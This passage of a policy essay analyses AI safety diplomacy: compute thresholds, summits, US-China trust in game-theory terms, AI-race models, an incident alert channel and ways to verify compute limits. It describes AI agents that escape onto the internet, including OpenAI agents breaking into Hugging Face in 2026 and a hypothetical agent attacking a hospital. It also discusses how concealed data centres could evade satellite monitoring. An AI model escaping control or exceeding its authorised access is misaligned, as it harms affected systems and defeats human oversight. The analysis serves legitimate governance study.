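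The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose each modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A startup that trained a model on 50 chips for 30 days would use about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of the threshold. A company that used 2,000 chips for 90 days would use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold. Similarly, Baker and colleagues' study of how countries could check each other's compliance considered only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors would not intrude on smaller projects.

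A threshold does not remove the problem completely:

- **Challengers.** The burden falls hardest on a company that has only just crossed the line. If testing a model cost £10 million, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning £10 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one earning £50 million.
- **Startups that use other companies' models.** If the rule persuaded a large developer to stop publishing its models, small firms that built products on them would suffer without ever being regulated.
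- **Efficient training.** Moonshot appears to have come close to GPT-5's performance with less than a tenth of the compute. If dangerous models keep getting cheaper to train, regulators may have to lower the threshold until it catches smaller companies.

Governments can reduce the first of these problems by doing some of the testing themselves, as Britain's institute does. The other two are harder to fix. They are reasons to include startups and open-source developers when writing the rules, as James Clough of Robin AI wanted in 2023, and to review the threshold often. But they are weak reasons to avoid the subject, since the largest developers would then decide for themselves how much testing was enough.

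### What happened when governments changed the agenda

By early 2025 some governments had begun to act on parts of the objection. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety, then said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He said that safety concerns had not all gone "out the window", but he wanted governments to concentrate on growth. The Los Angeles Times treated the speech as a sign of a widening three-way rift over AI (*JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

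Some businesses welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" after the emphasis on safety at the British and Korean summits. Companies can evidently lobby against a safety agenda as well as for one, so a government does not escape their influence by dropping safety from the agenda.

Three days after Vance spoke, Britain renamed its institute. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* presented the new name as a change of priorities. The announcement did emphasize growth, and it included an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". It still covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it gained a team to study criminal misuse, including using AI to make images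 of child sexual abuse.

Loss of control also stayed on the list. Ten days later, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Britain had therefore kept the remote dangers that critics of Bletchley complained about and dropped bias, a present harm that many of them wanted it to address. The new name reflects how ministers wanted to present the institute more than which risks it studied.

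The change went furthest in New Delhi. Brookings reported that India opened the summit to 300,000 people. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient use of energy. The security section recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" but omits the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had discussed at Seoul.

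It is doubtful that this did much for local industry. The signatories only "take note" of a charter, platform, network or guide six times, and the text commits no government to spending money or opening a market. Companies announced huge investments that week, but they may well have planned them anyway. Putting growth first can evidently produce as weak a declaration as putting safety first.

Safety work continued outside the declaration. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the international scientific report, which covered tests for dangerous abilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level. But governments lost momentum towards common thresholds. Such thresholds might have helped them judge how serious it was when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face five months later, though no declaration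 would have kept the agents out.

### The fear of helping China win

One version of the objection is that safety rules hand the lead in AI to China. Baker and colleagues quote an unnamed American legislator who feared that AI could be very destructive, but also that aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, told Nextgov that regulation had held back Europe's AI industry. He hoped Vance's speech would encourage Europeans to "race alongside us" while China pursued very different goals.

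Iain Duncan Smith linked the two British disputes. He told PoliticsHome that Britain had become "completely dependent" on China, that China should not be at the summit, and that the government should build up resilience and skills in its own economy. He may have been right about resilience, but Britain could have trained more engineers without Sunak withdrawing a Chinese minister's invitation.

Safety rules often delay companies or cost them money, but they help China only if Chinese companies are not equally burdened, which depends on whether the rules cover them. An agreement that delayed both sides equally would leave the American lead intact. Anyone who worries that rules will help China therefore has a reason to want China in the talks, as Elon Musk argued at Bletchley. That worry is a reason to oppose all rules only if no agreement could bind both sides.

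Baker and colleagues add that a country that exercises restraint alone can lose its lead and still be in nearly as much danger. This strengthens both the competitive argument against a rule that applies only to Americans and the case for a shared rule.

If Washington could not tell whether Beijing was complying, the case against costly rules would be strong again. Rules that cost little would still make sense, as would rules that help the country adopting them whatever its rival does. For example, requiring American companies to protect their models from theft would make it harder for China to catch up.

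An agreement could even help American companies sell more chips abroad. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, partly because it cannot be sure how buyers will use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if it could check, it could replace some of these broad bans with narrower limits and allow more sales. A government that puts industry first would have a commercial reason to invest in verification.

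American policy in November 2026 allowed only some of this. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His understanding with Xi on military AI suggests that he will still accept narrow agreements with China that do not slow American companies.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested an even easier place to start. He told VOA that each government could explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it could do about them within its own system. These talks would not delay any company's next model, so even a government that puts its own industry first could agree to them.

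## When rivals can rely on each other's promises

A government can trust a rival without any goodwill between them, in the sense that it expects the rival to do a particular thing. Drivers on a two-lane road trust oncoming strangers to keep to their own side because a head-on crash would hurt everyone. This kind of trust comes in degrees and can differ from one act to another. Washington might be 90% sure that Beijing would warn it about an escaped AI agent, but only 10% sure that Beijing would respect a limit on training.

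When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he spoke of their "very special relationship" and said there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Taken literally, that gives Beijing no assurance about what a later president would do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given a better reason for confidence nine days earlier, when he said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" but that both needed to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A promise based on interests can survive a change of leader, as long as those interests stay the same.

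### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem. Suppose two countries have promised to develop AI carefully, and each must decide whether to keep that promise or race ahead. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country, and the other country faces the same numbers.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
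|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 4 |
| It races while its rival is careful | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It is careful while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in the top two numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain its rival will keep a promise to be careful gains the most by breaking its own.

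In the assurance game, each country likes mutual care best and races only because it is afraid of being careful alone. Let *q* be the probability that its rival will be careful:

- Being careful is worth 4*q* + 0(1 − *q*), or 4*q*.
- Racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*.

Being careful is the better choice when 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q*, where *q* is the chance a country gives that its rival will be careful. This means *q* must be above 2/3. At 60%, care is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the country races even though it would prefer that neither did. At 80%, care is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it chooses care.

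The two-thirds figure depends on the payoffs. If a country has some protection against being left behind, so that being careful alone is worth 1 instead of 0, it needs only a 50% chance that its rival will be careful. If instead racing alone is worth 3.5 rather than 3, the country needs an 80% chance. A government can therefore make cooperation easier without becoming more trustworthy, for example by making its rival less vulnerable to a broken promise.

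Each government also has to consider what the other believes. Beijing might want to be careful and believe that Washington wants the same, but still race because it thinks Washington doubts that Beijing does. A government therefore has some reason to make its caution visible.

Which game the United States and China are playing depends on the subject and on what their leaders believe. Trump's line that "whoever wins AI, wins" describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best outcome is to race while the other holds back. A leader who thought racing could produce an AI system nobody could control would rate that outcome much lower, and might see an assurance game instead. This is a good argument for the conversation about risks that Sam Bresnick recommended, because that conversation could change what each government wants even if neither promises anything.

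### When cheating doesn't pay

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government needs some reason to keep its word besides confidence in its rival. The usual one is fear of getting caught. Suppose a government that cheats gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if somebody does. Count keeping the promise as zero, and let *p* be the probability of detection. The government can then expect (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* from cheating. Keeping the promise pays when that is less than zero:

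*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, or *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose a country secretly lets a company skip a safety test to release a model a month early. The country gains 1 if nobody finds out, but loses 4 if other countries do, because they stop sharing their own test results. Keeping the promise is the better choice if the chance of detection is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so even fairly poor monitoring might be enough.

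If the country secretly trained a much stronger model than the agreement allows, it would gain 9 if undetected and lose only 1 if caught, because other countries have few ways to punish it. The chance of detection would have to be above 90% to deter it.

A decisive AI lead, one so large that rivals could neither catch up nor punish the leader effectively, would make the condition even harder to meet because it would raise *G* and lower *L* together. With a gain of 99 and a loss of 1, the chance of detection would have to exceed 99%. If the country expected to lose nothing, only certain detection would remove the expected gain. This matters if even one government believes such a lead is within reach, whether or not it is right.

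How early monitors can detect cheating matters as much as whether they can detect it, because the formula also assumes that a government that gets caught loses whatever it gained. That makes sense if inspectors find an illegal training run early and stop it, but a country that has finished training a model can keep it. In that case, keeping the promise is the better choice only if *p* is greater than *G*/*L*. The required chance of detection for the skipped test rises from 20% to 25%. For the secret model, even certain detection would not be enough, because *G*/*L* is 9.

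Penalties work only if the other side is willing to impose them. A government may hesitate to suspend an agreement that also protects its own people, or to restrict trade that its own companies depend on. China's behaviour after its 2015 promise on commercial hacking seems to have varied with how likely American penalties were, roughly as the formula would predict.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which only the first team to build a powerful AI system matters. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster. A team that chooses 0.3, for example,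 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

The model includes "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds a safe system. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams both know their capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. With maximum enmity, the follower will do this, because a nearly 30% chance of winning safely is better than no chance. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to 0.2, where the follower can't overtake it even by cutting its safety to zero.

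With less enmity, the leader can afford to be more careful:

| Value to the follower of a safe win by the leader (its own safe win = 1) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower gets 0.2 (half of 0.4) by accepting the leader's victory and cannot get more than 0.2 by overtaking the leader, so it has no reason to try. In this model, an American lead therefore makes the race safer only to the extent that the lead is large or that China finds an American victory acceptable. The same would be true of a Chinese lead.

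The paper finds that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose the two teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. The risk rises because a team that knows it is just behind can win for certain by cutting safety a little, while a team that doesn't know where it stands would only slightly improve its chance of winning.

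The finding is a warning about one supposed benefit of talks, that Washington would learn how far China had got. If American officials found out that China was only weeks behind, they might cut testing. But the finding doesn't imply that rivals should tell each other nothing, because the information in the model is only about how capable the teams are. The teams cannot make promises or find out whether a rival is keeping one, and information about a rival's caution would help in an assurance game.

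In any case, Washington and Beijing cannot go back to knowing nothing about each other's progress, because companies publish their AI models' scores and anyone can test an open-weight model. Among other simplifications, the race model assumes that one winner takes everything, whereas several companies have released AI models of similar strength within months of each other. The percentages above are no guide to the actual danger, but the race model shows why a close race between hostile rivals is worse than a race that one side is winning easily.

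### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The two governments have reached four understandings about AI since 2024, none of which limits what their companies can build.

| Date | What they agreed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons | How either country could check |
| May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | What the talks should produce |
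| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and an incident channel | Which incidents count and who runs the channel |
| November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account | Which decisions count and what involvement means |

Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that President Joe Biden and Xi agreed not to let software launch nuclear weapons. Each country gives up little by keeping this promise, because a mistake by its own software could destroy a government that broke it. A government would be most tempted to break it if it feared a surprise attack that would kill its leaders before they could respond, because an automatic system could still retaliate. Confidence in the promise could therefore fade as fear of a surprise attack grows, which is when the promise matters most.

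The agreement to talk about AI came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, was more cautious about the trade and investment boards that the leaders set up during the visit. It called them "a management device" rather than a settlement, and said they left AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room".

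AI soon became part of the economic talks anyway. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

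Putting economic officials in charge helps because they meet often and both Bessent and He can reach their presidents. But it also makes the AI talks easier to sacrifice in a trade dispute. According to Ng, the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the same people will be arguing about tariffs while trying to keep a safety channel open.

Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it AI and said "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said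 the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference in names is harmless, but if the governments similarly disagreed about what counts as an "incident", one could be waiting for a warning that the other saw no reason to send.

The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments will need to coordinate the military and AI channels, because an AI accident could easily look like a military cyberattack at first.

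Trump's statements made American policy harder to predict. The first dialogue took place while he was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In November, he said that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Chinese officials could probably predict American conduct better by watching what Bessent's department does than by following each of these remarks.

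### A military promise without a text

The understanding on military AI is harder to rely on than the incident channel, because no written statement includes it and the public knows of it mainly from Bessent's television interview on 20 November. Xinhua reported Xi's usual call for human control of AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems. The Chinese accounts are compatible with Bessent's but do not confirm his.

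Bessent's description was also ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover software that picks out a vehicle in drone footage and decides to follow it, while the second might cover only the launch of an attack. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* pointed out that the governments still had to decide what counted as major and how much human participation was enough.

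Such vagueness can damage trust even if both countries are honest. Suppose an American commander approves an operation, and software then chooses 500 targets. Washington might say a human was involved because the commander approved the whole operation. If Beijing thought a human had to approve each target, it would count 500 violations. Chinese commanders might then stop following the rule, and Washington would see that as cheating.

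A written text with examples would reduce this danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. He wanted clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, because commanders under pressure might otherwise rely on a machine's recommendations. The two governments could work through a few imaginary cases together without revealing anything about their weapons, and would quickly learn whether they meant the same thing.

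### The next meetings

The Shenzhen summit did not replace the second round of the AI dialogue. United Daily News reported that the governments had set the round for the 27th, apparently of November, and had discussed its agenda and participants several times. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. A caption with the column still listed the dialogue as due in November.

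These reports show that officials planned a meeting, but not that they held one, so it would be wrong to credit the second round with any agreement. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but that exchange is also unconfirmed.

The G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 is also not evidence of further progress, because Ng reported only that Trump and Xi were expected to meet there. The November commitments are therefore the latest that can be counted.

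### How an alert would work

Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes onto the internet and breaks into an American hospital's computers. Five things have to happen for the incident channel to help.

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the agent and work out where it came from. OpenAI needed over a week to link its own agents to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so the hospital may well notice first. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. It is unclear whether Washington could also use the channel to ask Beijing whether an unidentified agent was Chinese.

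2. **Domestic reporting.** The company has to tell the Chinese government, which is why Paul Triolo, the technology policy consultant, thought both countries would need reporting rules. The governments would have to set a deadline and decide whether the rules cover models that companies use only internally.

3. **Threshold.** Chinese officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Washington. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, Beijing would send a warning as soon as the agent broke in. Under Chan's, it might wait until the hospital could no longer treat patients.

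4. **Notification.** Someone in Beijing has to contact someone in Washington who understands the message. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Public statements do not say who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes.

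5. **Response.** The American government has to warn the hospital, and the Chinese company has to shut the agent down. The governments have not said publicly what should happen after an alert. They might agree to confirm that they have received it, share technical details that help to block the agent, and hold off on retaliation while they investigate.

If the threshold for reporting is too low, officials will receive so many minor reports that they may overlook a serious one, and each report may reveal something about the sender's models. If it is too high, warnings will arrive after the damage is done. One solution would be for engineers to exchange routine reports and for senior officials to hear only about emergencies.

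Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that orders an attack will not announce it. The channel could also help with attacks by criminals, whom neither government wants to protect. But officials may not know at first whether they are dealing with an accident, a criminal or a foreign army.

The deterrence condition also helps explain when a government would send an alert. A government that stays silent avoids embarrassment and keeps its weaknesses hidden, but if the victim later traces the agent, that silence makes the accident look like an attack. Beijing therefore has a strong reason to report an agent already inside an American hospital, since the Americans may well trace it. It has much less reason to report a near miss inside a Chinese laboratory, although both countries would learn a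 great deal from near misses about how to prevent accidents.

The receiving government also has to believe the alert. A country that had deliberately attacked a hospital could claim that its agent had escaped, so a claim made after the attack is public proves little. A warning that arrives before the victim notices anything is more convincing, because a deliberate attacker would not want to alert its target. An early warning also helps limit the damage.

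### The effect of the chip restrictions

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times reported that the new measures covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought these curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test a fragile truce.

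The restrictions did not break any of the four AI understandings, since none of them promised China chips and export controls were deliberately left out of the September discussions. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence about whether Washington would send an alert after an accident, and stronger evidence that it wants to stay ahead in the wider competition.

But they may change the payoffs. In the assurance game, mutual care is worth 4 to each country. If Beijing thinks mutual care under chip restrictions would leave China permanently in second place, it might value that outcome at only 3.5. It would then need to be more than 80% sure that Washington would be careful, up from two thirds. If it valued mutual care at 3, the same as racing alone, it would prefer to race unless it was certain that Washington would be careful.

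The restrictions could have the opposite effect on Washington. If they slowed Chinese developers down, the United States would have less to fear from being careful alone. If being careful alone were worth 1 to Washington instead of 0, it would need to be only 50% sure that China would be careful too. A supporter of export controls might accept a policy that makes caution easier for Washington but harder for Beijing, particularly if the most dangerous models are American. The tradeoff is worse if the restrictions do little to slow China down, and the strongest Chinese models have so far stayed within months of the American ones.

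The restrictions also weaken the penalty for cheating, because losing access to American chips punishes China only if it would otherwise have had them. Suppose China would gain 1 from breaking an agreement undetected, but would lose 4 if it were caught and completely cut off from the chips. The threat deters cheating if the chance of detection is above 20%. If Washington has already imposed three quarters of that loss for other reasons, China has only 1 left to lose, and the chance of detection has to be above 50%.

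Washington could reply that it can restore the restrictions' value as an incentive by offering to relax them if Beijing keeps an agreement. To do this, it would have to bring chips back into the talks, and Beijing would have to want them. It is doubtful that Beijing wants the H200, but it may want better chips. Another drawback is that Chinese companies may move their training from rented computers abroad to Chinese chips at home, where outsiders would probably find it harder to monitor.

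How much the restrictions damage trust therefore depends on what is promised. They give Beijing little reason to ignore an alert about an escaped agent, which it would want to receive from any government. But they give it a strong reason to reject a limit on training, because it would suspect the limit was another way to keep China behind. Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen fit this pattern so far, since they went ahead despite the restrictions but did not produce a limit on either country's models.

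### Which promises build trust

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both countries might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build mutual trust. Starting with easy promises is sensible, but keeping them may not build much trust.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is a reliable partner on AI. A reliable partner would keep an easy promise 95% of the time, but an unreliable one would also keep it 90% of the time, because it would give up little by doing so. If Beijing keeps the promise, Washington should raise its estimate only to about 51%. Suppose a reliable partner would keep a harder promise 90% of the time and an unreliable one only 30%. If Beijing keeps that promise, the estimate should rise from 50% to 75%.

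Promising to attend another meeting is much easier than promising to send the first alert about an embarrassing accident, especially if the other government hasn't noticed it and relations are already bad. But easy promises can lead to harder ones, because officials get to know each other and learn how the other government works. Chris McGuire doubted that the two countries could agree on much more, but he said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the dialogue could help them understand the risks and build confidence, VOA reported.

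A government can also make its promises easier to believe by taking on a burden that an unreliable partner would avoid. For example, the United States and China could each publish a rule requiring their companies to report serious AI incidents within a day. Each could read the other's rule without access to a laboratory. The rules would not prove that companies were complying, but a government that refused to write one would struggle to convince its rival that it would send an alert.

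## How compliance with AI commitments could be checked

When a government publishes a rule that companies must report AI accidents, a rival can read the rule but still not know whether the companies obey it. To check whether anyone is keeping a promise, a rival needs three things:

- something to observe that looks different when somebody breaks the promise;
- access to it;
- a way to observe it without learning the other side's secrets, because a government that fears for its secrets will refuse access.

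Compliance with the ban on CFC-11 was easy to check because scientists could sample the gas in the air from neighbouring countries, and the samples contained no trade secrets. An AI training run gives off heat but no gas that would reveal it, and the chips that hold the evidence also hold the developer's most valuable secrets.

### Which promises an outsider could check

| Commitment | What there is to observe | Access needed | Secrets at risk |
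|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Nothing definite | None | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Orders and command software | Military systems | War plans |
| Incident reporting | Incidents that do harm abroad, but not near misses | Company logs | Weaknesses in models and defences |
| Testing an open-weight model before release | The model, once it is out | None | None |
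| Testing a closed model before release | The model's answers to the tests | The model, or a secure computer running it | The model's parameters and the test questions |
| Limit on training compute | Chips, electricity and the work the chips do | Data centres, except for very large runs | Code, data and model design |
| Limit on AI research | People, code and small experiments | Offices, staff and computers | Nearly everything |

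The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 gives an inspector something specific to check, which is whether an officer approved an attack or software launched it alone. But the records that could show this are in military command systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) criticizes current AI commitments for relying on each party to check itself, and suggests monitoring the compute that countries use to develop military AI. Compute is easier to count than military orders, and monitoring it might show how large a country's military AI projects were, but it could not show whether a person approved a particular strike.

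Compliance with incident reporting can be partly checked because victims notice some incidents themselves, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. If an American hospital traced an attack to a Chinese company's agent and Beijing had sent no warning, Washington would have good reason to think the system had failed, but it would learn nothing about near misses inside Chinese laboratories. The US-China incident channel is too new to judge even this way. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet operational by mid-November 2026 and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

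Testing an open-weight model after its release shows whether it is dangerous, but not whether the company tested it beforehand. An outsider testing a closed model also has to confirm that it is the one customers will use.

China's regulators already have some of the access needed to check compliance. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, says they can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But neither Chinese nor American rules give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. A foreign government that wanted to check Chinese testing would therefore depend on what Chinese officials chose to pass on.

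Limits on research are the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, from whistleblower schemes to AI programs that review a company's code. Scher reports an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

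Large training runs are easier to check because they need thousands of expensive chips.

### How many chips a training run needs

The calculation is simple:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip per second × seconds)

Suppose a developer wants to train a model in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, using 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, it contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 90 days, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 45 megawatts.

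| Total training compute | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Could satellites find an unconcealed site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | No |

The last column relies on Koopmanschap and Barten's view in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They assume about 1 kW per chip, which would put the 10²⁶ run at 32 MW instead of 45 MW, still well above the 10 MW threshold.

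Large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. The cooling equipment for a data centre with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found all the sites above 10 MW in its sample and none of the smaller ones.

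These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. The 10²⁶ run is therefore hard but not impossible to hide. They also caution that their 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

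Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about 30 times as many as the 10²⁶ run needs, but the missing chips probably have many owners.

### The draft treaty's thresholds

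The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with three main limits on hardware:

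- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The 16-chip limit therefore works well for enforcing the ban but much less well for enforcing the approval rule.

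The ban would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴, though people could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

A low limit on training compute is much harder to check than a high one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which would ban training above a specific amount of compute. This draft has the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Another proposal sets it at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. A run that just broke the highest limit would need about 320,000 chips, which satellites could probably find. A run that just broke the lowest would need 320, so checking would depend on inspectors, records and informants.

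Any fixed limit on compute also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after one year, close to the satellite limit, and 400 after four. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI more capable. It would work only if governments could check compliance with both the compute limit, which is the easiest promise to observe, and the research restrictions, which are the hardest.

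The draft's sponsors say governments lack the political will for it today. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the demanding limits later.

### Six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues break the problem down into four questions. Did a company produce its declared models and outputs in the way it says? Do those models have the properties the rules require? Did the company's known data centres do any other work? Does anyone have a hidden data centre? They then propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

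| Layer | What it measures | Who must cooperate | Readiness and main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | Chip designers and owners | Basic versions exist; nobody can yet confirm at scale that a finished chip matches its published design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Data-centre operators | Taps need design and vetting; analysts need a way to show that the chips did only the declared work |
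| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar signals, plus repeats of some declared work | Operators, and both governments to build a secure computer for the repeats | Sensors could fit existing sites; estimating how much work a signal represents is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Staff, and a government that will protect them | Nearly ready; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
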